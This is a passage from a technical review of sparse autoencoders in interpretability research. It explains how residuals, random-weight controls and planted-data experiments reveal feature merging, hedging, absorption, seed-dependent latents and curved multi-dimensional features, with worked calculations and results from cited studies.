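With planted data, the experimenter can measure how much of the residual comes from the features and how much from the added noise by making each input twice, with the same features at the same strengths but freshly drawn noise. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two residuals. The part that depends only on the features is the same in both, while the effects of the added noise are independent. The average of $r_1 \cdot r_2$ is therefore the squared length of the feature part, and the rest of the residual's average squared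 length comes from the added noise. The feature part includes superposition noise and the effects of missed and merged features. Experimenters can't do this with a real network, because rerunning the same text reproduces the same activation, including its noise.

Superposition noise makes training harder, but it does not necessarily change what the SAE gets wrong. In a small test in *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with too low an L0 mixed correlated features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let the feature directions overlap slightly, they had to raise the L0 from 1.8 to 1.9 because the SAE broke down too badly at 1.8. At 1.9, it mixed the same features in the same pattern, but a bit less cleanly.

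The more serious danger is that an SAE learns to fit the interference. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench runs, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance as the number of dimensions fell and overlap grew, even though they recovered the features less well, apparently because they were fitting the interference.

These SAEs choose latents one at a time, and in this experiment they always took 25 steps. Training minimised the length of the residual after the last step. If the encoder has already found the features it has learned, or has made a mistake, it uses the remaining steps to subtract whichever vectors happen to fit.

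Random vectors fit data better by chance in fewer dimensions. By the formula at the start of this section, 25 active latents from a random dictionary of 4,096 would explain about 12% of any data in 1,536 dimensions, 21% in 768 and 45% in 256. Matching pursuit would do better, because it chooses each vector after subtracting what the previous ones explain. The other SAEs choose all their latents in one step, so they benefit less from chance fits and suffer more from interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat in practice, despite their known theoretical limits.

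### SAEs with random parts

Random vectors can explain so much that it raises the question of how well they do on the other tests researchers use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with some parts kept random. In one version, the dictionary vectors stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights were frozen and only the dictionary and the firing thresholds learned. A "soft-frozen" version let the dictionary vectors move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

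The best of these came close to fully trained SAEs. On interpretability, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. This score is a language model's accuracy at distinguishing texts that activate a latent from texts that do not, given a short description of the latent. On sparse probing with a single latent, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 on both tests. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test checks whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

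However, no single SAE with random parts achieved all of these scores. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, on one layer of Gemma 2.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen dictionary, drawn with the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
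| Frozen dictionary, all directions equally likely | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen dictionary nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on reconstruction and editing. Its vectors also contained some information about the real activations, because the researchers drew them from a normal distribution with the same covariance.

The explained variance separates fairly well into contributions from chance, covariance and training. For a dictionary with all directions equally likely, the formula for random vectors predicts 0.41 on Gemma 2, and the SAE scored 0.43. On Llama 3, which has more dimensions, the formula predicts 0.30 and the SAE scored 0.27. These scores are close to what chance predicts, so they contain almost no information about the models. Drawing the vectors with the right covariance raised the Gemma 2 score from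 0.43 to 0.57, and full training raised it to 0.85. Only the increase from 0.57 to 0.85 could reflect sparse features, and it doesn't prove that the SAE found the true ones.

The soft-frozen SAE is the hardest to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that its latents have almost no chance of being able to point exactly along a given feature, and concludes that its good scores cannot come from learning meaningful directions. But a latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can start perpendicular to a feature and still turn until its similarity with that feature is $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. The best of 73,728 random vectors would typically reach only about 0.1. Even with a stricter limit of 0.95, which the paper also tried, a latent could reach 0.31. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have partly learned real features, which makes it a poor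 stand-in for an SAE that has learned nothing.

The differences from full training are also more consistent than "match" suggests. Across two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, with three random seeds each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The fully frozen versions still show convincingly that probing is a weak test, because it picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and some of those will correlate with the concept by chance. A probing score of 0.72 should therefore be compared with the random dictionary's score, which is only 0.03 lower, rather than with guessing, which is 0.22 lower.

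### SAEs on networks with random weights

Another control randomises the network rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several randomised versions. In some, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the model's input.

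In many settings, latents from randomised models had interpretability scores and explained variances similar to those from trained models. The interpretability scores for randomised models were relatively low at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap in small models fits an earlier finding, which Heap and colleagues cite, that such scores could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

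They also ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. Interpretability scores then fell almost to chance, and explained variance was often far lower. So a high interpretability score seems to require activations that depend consistently on the text.

Heap and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a random network still passes on structure from its input, so an SAE may be describing that structure correctly. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of feature directions, $x = Yw$. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WY)w$, a sum of the same features at the same strengths but in new directions. Even in a model with random embeddings, each token has its own fixed vector, so the embeddings amount to a planted dataset with tens of thousands of features, exactly one of which is active at each position before the network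 mixes positions. A latent that fires on a single token has found one of these features.

Random layers may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated planted data following Sharkey and colleagues, along with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation. At a given explained variance, SAEs needed far less activation on the planted data. After both datasets passed through a small random two-layer network, the difference nearly disappeared. Heap and colleagues took this as a sign that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input. A comparison with Gaussian noise can therefore show that activations have sparse structure, but not that the structure came from features in the input or from training.

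A random transformer is therefore a good control for testing whether an SAE has found something the network learned. It doesn't work well for testing whether there are any features at all, which requires Gaussian data.

Heap and colleagues also looked for a measure that does separate trained from random networks. They calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as it should if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it stayed low, because most latents fired on one token or a few. But the spread was also high for the model running on noise, where latents fired on many unrelated tokens. So a wide spread is evidence of an abstract feature only if the latent also has a high interpretability score.

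## The residual when features are merged

Suppose feature $A$ fires on 20% of inputs, and feature $B$ fires on half of those and never without $A$. For example, $A$ could be "dog" and $B$ "golden retriever". Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. An SAE with only one latent can't fully represent both features. Training favours a latent that mixes them, because it leaves a smaller residual than one that represents only $A$.

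### Two features and one latent

Let the latent's direction be $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with the first coordinate along $A$ and the second along $B$. The best activation for an input $x$ is $v \cdot x$, which removes $(v \cdot x)^2$ from the input's squared length. On 10% of inputs $A$ fires alone and $x = (1, 0)$. On another 10% both fire and $x = (1, 1)$. Averaged over all inputs, the latent removes

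$$0.1\cos^2\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

from a total of 0.3. A latent exactly along $A$ removes 0.2 and leaves a mean squared error of 0.100. The best angle is about 32°, which gives the direction (0.85, 0.53) and an error of only 0.038.

This merged latent produces a reconstruction error every time it fires. When $A$ fires alone, the reconstruction contains 0.72 of $A$ and 0.45 of $B$, although $B$ is absent from the input. When both fire, it contains 1.17 of $A$ and 0.72 of $B$. Both errors lie along the same line, perpendicular to the latent's direction.

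| Input | Share of inputs | Residual if $A$ and $B$ are merged, along (−0.53, 0.85) | Residual if $B$ is missed, along $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ alone | 10% | −0.53 | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 10% | +0.32 | +1 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.038 | 0.100 |

So a missed feature leaves a residual with one sign, while a merged latent leaves one that changes sign depending on which features are on. The contrast is weaker when $B$ is rare. As long as $B$ never fires without $A$, the best angle satisfies

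$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A \text{ alone})}$$

If $B$ fires only a fifth of the time that $A$ does, and always with $A$, the latent tilts by 13° and the residual is −0.23 when $A$ fires alone and +0.74 when both fire. With some noise added, this residual would be easy to mistake for a missed feature.

The latent's own activation provides a second check. The merged latent fires at 0.85 when $A$ is alone and at 1.38 when both features are on, so on the inputs where it fires, a higher activation goes with a higher residual. A clean latent for $A$ fires at 1 in both cases, and its activation gives no information about the missed $B$. (The check has to leave out the inputs on which the latent is off. Over all inputs, the average product of activation and residual is exactly zero, because the best latent has already removed everything it can.)

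*Broken Latents*, a study of SAEs with too many or too few latents, found the same pattern in a larger test with 20 features and five latents. Two of the features fired only when a third, their parent, also fired. The latents for these two also contained part of the parent, and their activations peaked around four values, while each of the other latents had a single peak. Penalising a latent's weaker activations restored the true features in this test. The penalty did not work well on language models, where the peaks probably overlap too much.

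Merging also complicates the test from the section on missed features, in which a second SAE learns from the residual. Since activations cannot be negative, the second SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent this one line. One of them has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with $B$, and the original merged latent has 0.85 with $A$. With a cut-off of 0.8, the experimenter would count both features as recovered, although neither SAE has learned either feature.

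### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, generated this kind of data with planted features and named the effect feature hedging. They used two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, both with strength 1, and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs, and they varied how the second depended on it.

| How often the second feature fires | What the latent learns |
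|---|---|
| 20% of the time, independently | The first feature only |
| 20% of the time when the first is on, otherwise never | The first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% when the first is on, 10% when it is off | A mixture, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| 10% when the first is on, 20% when it is off | The first feature minus some of the second |

The formula for the best angle predicts the second row well, since the tangent of 13° is 0.24.

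In the first row the latent is clean, but the decoder's constant vector picks up 0.2 of the second feature, which is that feature's average strength. In every row, the constant vector supplies roughly the amount of the second feature expected when the latent is off, and the latent adds or subtracts the difference when it is on. A missed feature can therefore leave a residual with two signs, here +0.8 when the second feature fires and −0.2 when it doesn't, so the experimenter should measure the sign relative to the residual on inputs where neither feature is on.

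An L1 penalty prevents hedging only in the third row, because that is the only case where mixing makes the latent fire more often. When the second feature never fires alone, a latent that contains some of it fires on the same inputs as before. A latent that contains a negative amount of the second feature also has no extra firings for the penalty to discourage.

With two latents instead of one, the SAE learned both features perfectly in the third and fourth rows, even with a weak L1 penalty. Hedging is therefore a kind of merging that a larger dictionary can fix. To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old dictionary vectors moved along the directions of the new ones, minus their movement along random directions. The difference was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still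 above zero with 65,536. This suggests that old latents had contained parts of what the new ones learned, though an SAE that divides a curve into smaller arcs might produce the same movement.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found another possible sign of merging in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. A handful of dictionary vectors were the closest matches for dozens of unrelated concepts among the 83 tested. The paper takes this as evidence that the dictionary has too few separate latents. It could also mean that the directions measured for the concepts shared a component.

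### An L0 below the true value

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still merge them if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the feature correlated with all four, in a negative amount when the correlations were negative.

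A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the true dictionary with a trained one, both limited to an L0 of 5. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, and the trained one, which mixed features in every latent, had 2.73. The true dictionary's error is about what one would expect, since representing the five strongest features on each input leaves about six in the residual, with strengths a little below 1. These make the residual one-signed, as missed features do, even though the dictionary contains all of them. The trained SAE replaces these large errors with smaller ones that change sign.

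With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, though their latents barely resembled the planted features. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting explained variance against L0. On such a plot, the correct dictionary would look worse whenever L0 is too low.

An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. This suggests that an experimenter who doesn't know the true L0 should start high and reduce it.

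*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to find the right value without knowing the true features. It rests on the idea that a clean dictionary vector should have almost no projection on an input that lacks its feature, whereas a mixed vector will project onto many inputs. The steps are as follows:

1. Train SAEs with a range of L0 values.
2. For each SAE, take a batch of $b$ inputs, subtract the decoder's constant vector, and compute the dot product of every input with every dictionary vector.
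3. Sort all the dot products from largest to smallest and read off the one in position $n \times b$. Here $n$ should be well above any plausible L0 and at most about half the number of latents.
4. Choose the L0 that makes this number smallest.

In the test with 50 features, the curve had its minimum at the true L0 of 11 for both values of $n$ shown, 12 and 18, but it was nearly flat just above 11. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors is simpler to compute and also had its minimum at 11.

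The results are less clear on language models. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, the number rose steeply as L0 fell below around 200, close to where sparse probing worked best. But on one Gemma layer, the minimum was somewhere in a wide, nearly flat range at higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the method as a guide for avoiding an L0 that is clearly too low. By that standard, many public SAEs have too low an L0, since values below 100 are common.

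### Absorption

If we now give the SAE from the first example two latents for $A$ and $B$, it could learn one feature with each and leave no residual. But another dictionary also leaves no residual. Its first latent points along $A$ but fires only when $B$ is off, and its second points halfway between $A$ and $B$ and fires at 1.41 when both are on.

| Dictionary | Residual | Average number of active latents | Average sum of activations |
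|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $A$ without $B$, and $A$ plus $B$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, so any pressure towards sparsity selects the wrong one. This is feature absorption, which the section on building datasets introduced. The latent for $A$ misses half of $A$'s firings. No test on the residual can detect this, so the experimenter has to compare the latent's firings with the planted ones.

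Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption*, using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all of them fired independently, the SAE learned them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could fire only when the common one did, the SAE learned the second dictionary in the table. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* uses the same data and gives an example in which a single latent fires at 1.42 when both features have strength 1.

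Absorption leaves a trace in the residual if the two features vary independently in strength. When *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* let the parent's strength vary a little, the child's latent contained a fixed amount of the parent, and the parent's latent fired weakly to supply the rest. The parent's latent fired at 0.20 when the parent had strength 1.00, at 0.10 for 0.90, and not at all for 0.75, so the fixed amount must be about 0.8. When the parent is weaker than this, the reconstruction contains too much of it, and the parent's latent cannot fire negatively to correct this. The residual is then slightly negative along the parent's direction, but only while the child is on.

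The trace in the residual is larger if the child sometimes appears without its parent. In one run this happened on 5% of the child's firings. With a strong L1 penalty, the SAE still used a combined latent, which fired at 0.70 when the child was alone. If this latent points halfway between the two features, half of the input's squared length stays in the residual when the child is alone, but such inputs are so rare that the effect on explained variance would be tiny.

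The SAE's weights provide better evidence. In hedging, a latent's encoder and dictionary vector contain the same mixture. In absorption, the parent latent's dictionary vector is clean, but its encoder has a negative weight on the child, which stops the parent from firing. Hedging becomes less severe in wider SAEs, whereas *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs trained on Gemma 2. In one of these, the latent for words that start with S did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to "short" did. That latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent normally would, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction.

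Forcing the encoder to use the same vectors as the dictionary prevents this asymmetry. It eliminated absorption in the small planted tests, even with slight superposition. But *Broken Latents* found that such SAEs still merge features when they have fewer latents than there are features, and showed similar problems on Gemma 2.

Matryoshka SAEs resist absorption because the first part of their dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own. If the parent's latent is in that part, it has to fire even when the child does, since no other latent there would supply the parent. This probably helped them on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed two thirds of the features in hierarchies. However, the first part is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's latent, and absorption subtracts some from its encoder, so Chanin and colleagues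 tried to make the two cancel by adjusting the first part's weight in training. With one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. When the children accompanied 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings, no single weight suited all three. The best one left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common.

### Features that come in combinations

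Features can also merge when neither is the parent of the other. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues planted two sets of two features, following an example of shapes and colours. Every input contained one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with the two shapes in opposite directions along one axis and the two colours in opposite directions along the other, so every shape-colour pair lay on a diagonal.

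SAEs trained on these two-dimensional activations learned the diagonals. When the two features on an input always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found any true feature. When the strengths were independent, almost all SAEs learned the pairs, regardless of the learning rate or L1 penalty.

The L1 penalty favours the pairs in both cases, but not equally. Suppose a shape has strength $a$ and a colour has a smaller strength $b$. A dictionary of single features reconstructs the input exactly with activations that add up to $a + b$. A dictionary of diagonals also reconstructs it exactly, by using two of them:

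$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,a$$

If the strengths are always equal, the diagonals reduce the penalty by 29%. If the strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reduction is only 6%. Surprisingly, given this difference, the SAEs learned pairs more consistently when strengths were independent, which Anders and colleagues also found strange. Merging need not leave any residual in either case.

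Anders and colleagues also tried a dataset in which 75% of inputs contained just one feature. For such an input, the penalty is $\sqrt2\,a$ with the diagonals and $a$ with the single feature. Over the whole dataset, the true dictionary's penalty should be about 18% lower than the diagonals'. More SAEs found the true features, but many still learned pairs. If the calculation is right, those SAEs had probably got stuck during training in a solution with a higher penalty.

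One proposed remedy is to penalise dictionary vectors that have high cosine similarity with one another. It failed here because the four diagonals are the four true directions rotated by 45°, so they are as far apart from one another as the true directions are.

Excess latents can cause the same problem. *Broken Latents* trained an SAE with eight latents on four independent features. The SAE learned one feature twice and used another latent for a combination of two features. That latent fired in place of the two features' individual latents.

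SAEs can fail to separate features without cleanly merging them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted features that fire only when another one does and trained 200 SAEs, expecting either full recovery or merging, but none of the SAEs did either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine similarity with the true features was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many latents were active as there were planted features. The exact optimum in the two-feature case is known to merge the features, so Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach it. The runs covered only 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings, and such dense activations suggest that the sparsity penalty had little effect in them. Still, calculations about the best possible dictionary, including those in this section, describe what training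 pushes towards, and training may stop before reaching it.

### Latents that change with the random seed

Some latents appear in one SAE but not in another trained on the same data from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these latents describe real features rather than noise, and that the features lie too close together for an SAE to separate.

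The researchers tested this idea on planted data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features at strength 1. They trained TopK SAEs from several random starts and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, and the latents for these features reappeared almost every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly.

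These 20 features are hard to separate. If they are spread around a circle, neighbours are on average 18° apart, and a latent midway between two neighbours misses only about 2% of either one's squared length. On about half of the inputs, at least two features from the plane are active. Their sum is a single point in the plane, which many different combinations of latents can produce. Different SAEs can therefore learn different sets of directions without much increase in error.

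The plane was more reproducible than the latents. The latents for the 20 features occupied fewer dimensions than those for the ordinary features, and the subspaces they spanned in different SAEs were clearly more alike than random ones. The same pattern held for other numbers of active features and for shared subspaces of other dimensions. But the SAEs do not seem to have recovered the plane cleanly. Four latents spaced evenly around it would be enough to give every direction in the plane a match above 0.7, so a reappearance rate of 25% suggests that many of the latents point partly out of the plane.

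The residual can help to recover the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent $j$ was active, with activation $f_j$ and dictionary vector $v_j$, and added its contribution back to the residual:

$$r_j = x - \hat{x} + f_j v_j$$

The residual $r_j$ is the input minus the stable latents' contributions. If the stable latents are correct and only one feature from the plane is on, $r_j$ is exactly that feature, even if $v_j$ points in the wrong direction. The unstable latent only determines which inputs are used. Gerasimov and colleagues sorted these residuals into 20 groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They then replaced the unstable dictionary vectors with the 20 centres. The new vectors matched the true features substantially better, though not perfectly, and the stable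 part of the dictionary hardly changed.

This distinguishes unstable latents that represent features from ones that fit noise. If the plane contained only Gaussian noise, the vectors $r_j$ would form one smooth cloud. K-means would still return 20 centres, so an experimenter should run the same procedure on a null dataset and check whether the groups in the original data are tighter.

Gerasimov and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic, not a training method. It requires knowing how many features are in the plane, which nobody knows for a real network. When they froze the new vectors and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve.

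They also trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The unstable latents fired less often and contributed little to reconstruction, but the subspace they spanned in one SAE approximated the one in another well. This fits the planted model, except that the subspace has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors really use, was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. Two random subspaces that large would overlap a great deal, so the similarity between SAEs is weaker evidence than the planted result. Curved features can also make latents depend on the seed, and in SAEs trained on a randomly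 initialised GPT-2, most latents were unstable.

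## The residual when features are curved or multi-dimensional

Suppose a feature represents the time of day as a position on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has $m$ latents at equal distances around the circle. If only the closest latent fires, and the input lies at an angle $\varphi$ from it, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$. The residual has length $|\sin\varphi|$ and is perpendicular to the latent. Averaged over the whole circle, the squared error is

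$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m} \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2}{3m^2}$$

The SAE leaves a fraction 0.050 of the variance unexplained with eight latents and 0.013 with 16, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. With 16 latents, the SAE explains nearly 99% of the variance, although each latent represents only a period of an hour and a half.

Four latents are enough to remove the error completely if two can fire at once. They point along two perpendicular directions and their opposites, which are needed because activations cannot be negative. Every point on the circle is then a sum of at most two latents. The same approach works for any feature that, like the circle, lies in a small linear subspace. It does not work for the "onion" code at the end of this section, in which many features share one subspace and differ only in scale.

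### Recognising a circle in the residual

When one latent fires at a time, the residual changes steadily as the input moves along that latent's arc. With eight latents, the residual's component perpendicular to the latent runs from −0.38 to +0.38 and changes sign abruptly where the next latent's arc begins. This pattern differs from the residual of a missed feature, which has only one sign, and from that of a merged latent, which takes only a few separate values if the features have constant strengths.

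The residual of the circle is symmetric, so its skewness is zero in every direction, but it can still have heavy tails. If the feature fires on 10% of inputs, the excess kurtosis along any direction in the plane is about 24. High kurtosis without skewness is therefore evidence against both Gaussian noise and a missed feature.

The experimenter can also replace the encoder with an optimiser, as in the test for undetected features, but with a higher L0. The eight latents are 45° apart, so some pairs are perpendicular, and activating a second latent removes the whole error. A missed feature would mostly stay in the residual. The experimenter should compare the drop in error with the drop on a null dataset.

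### A circle that leaves no residual

An SAE with an L1 penalty has a reason to add latents even when four already reconstruct the circle perfectly. If the two latents on either side of a point may both fire, they reconstruct it exactly, and their activations add up to an average of

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m}$$

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. The penalty keeps falling, although the residual is zero throughout.

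Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The SAEs covered the circle with more and more latents, each firing on a shorter arc, which researchers call tiling. The total loss fell slightly with each added latent and levelled off only after dozens. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result for spheres of any dimension. If a dictionary already has one vector for each dimension of the sphere's subspace, adding any other direction from that subspace lowers the best achievable L1 loss, as long as the penalty is not too strong. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

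### Why more dimensions look like noise

Latents cover a surface much less efficiently than a curve. If $n$ latents divide a $D$-dimensional manifold into equal patches, each patch's width is proportional to $n^{-1/D}$. With one latent active, the squared error is proportional to the square of that width, or $n^{-2/D}$.

| Dimensions of the manifold | Fall in error from doubling the latents |
|---|---|
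| 1 (circle) | 75% |
| 2 (surface of a ball) | 50% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 50 | 3% |

For 50 dimensions the scaling exponent is −0.04, the same as Gao and colleagues found for Gaussian noise, so a scaling curve could not be used to distinguish such a feature from noise. If the feature fires rarely, the residual still has heavy tails. But if it is nearly always on, even kurtosis helps little, because the coordinates of a random point on a 50-dimensional sphere are very close to normally distributed.

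Allowing more latents to fire together helps far more than adding latents. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature whose values fill a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace. They prove that reconstructing every value to within a distance $\varepsilon$, with at most $k < d$ latents active, takes at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Suppose $d$ is 16 and we want to halve $\varepsilon$. The bound grows by a factor of $2^{15}$, or 32,768, with one active latent, but only by a factor of 8 with four and a factor of 2 with eight. With 16 active latents the error can be zero.

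Dalili and Mahdavi also tested this on planted data with 256 features in 768 dimensions. Each input had four active features, and the features' subspaces had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and their own alternative, SASA, in which latents form groups that switch on together. The table shows how much of the variance inside a feature's subspace each dictionary explained.

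| Dimensions of the feature | TopK, L0 = 64 | TopK, L0 = 32 | SASA, L0 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.6% | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 47.1% | 83.0% |

Halving L0 hardly affected most features, but the 16-dimensional ones lost about half of their explained variance. Four features averaging about eight dimensions each need roughly 33 active latents, slightly more than the 32 allowed. All features had the same average squared length, so those with the most dimensions had the least variance per dimension. An SAE with too few active latents therefore loses the least variance by dropping dimensions from those features.

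With an L0 of 64, the TopK SAE used about two latents per dimension, one for each sign, or 32 for a 16-dimensional feature. With an L0 of 32, it used 647 for a feature of that size. Since the dictionary has only 4,096 latents, many of the 647 probably contributed to several features, so some of the residual may come from merging. SASA did much better on the 16-dimensional features but worse on the one-dimensional ones, so a dictionary of groups doesn't fix every residual.

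### When a common manifold takes latents from rarer features

If tiling keeps reducing the loss, an SAE may do better to cover a common manifold more finely than to learn a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They assume that each latent represents only one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular. The total loss is then

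$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i), \qquad p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

where $p_i$ is the firing probability of the $i$-th most common feature and $n_i$ is its number of latents. A large $\alpha$ means that firing rates fall quickly from common features to rare ones. A small $\beta$ means that each feature's loss falls slowly as it gets more latents.

At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same to every feature that has any. The value of an extra latent is proportional to $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, so

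$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features learned grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only about 5.4 times as many features.

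A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dataset in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed just one latent each. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ far below it, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold. The residual would contain many missed features, and its slow decline would wrongly suggest that few features are left for larger dictionaries to learn.

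A circle is unlikely to have this effect, because its $\beta$ is 2. By the patch calculation, $\beta$ falls below 0.5 only for manifolds with more than four dimensions. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, the calculation gives about 0.3, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.05. Their figure is probably too low to use here because it describes the total loss, most of which is an L1 penalty that no number of latents can remove. The best division of latents depends on the part of the loss that more latents can reduce.

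The value of $\alpha$ is harder to establish. Michaud and colleagues measured how firing rates decline with rank in two of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to mean an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But firing rates in the model fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and $\beta$ could not be smaller than that. This seems to be a slip, and correcting it makes the harmful case look less likely. That case is still possible, because tiling divides a common feature's firings among many latents, which flattens the measured slope. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, comes from how language models improve with size and gives an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

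The best evidence against the harmful case comes from manifolds whose strength (distance from the origin) varies. When Michaud and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. They had learned a set of perpendicular directions and their opposites instead of tiling the manifold.

The encoder may explain this. A latent that fires when its input exceeds 0.9 responds to points within 26° of its direction on a circle of radius 1. At radius 2 it responds to points within 63°, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. The arc that a fixed threshold selects therefore changes with the radius. TopK has no such threshold, and doubling the whole input doesn't change the ranking of the latents. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their result may not extend to TopK.

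### Forty-eight planted manifolds

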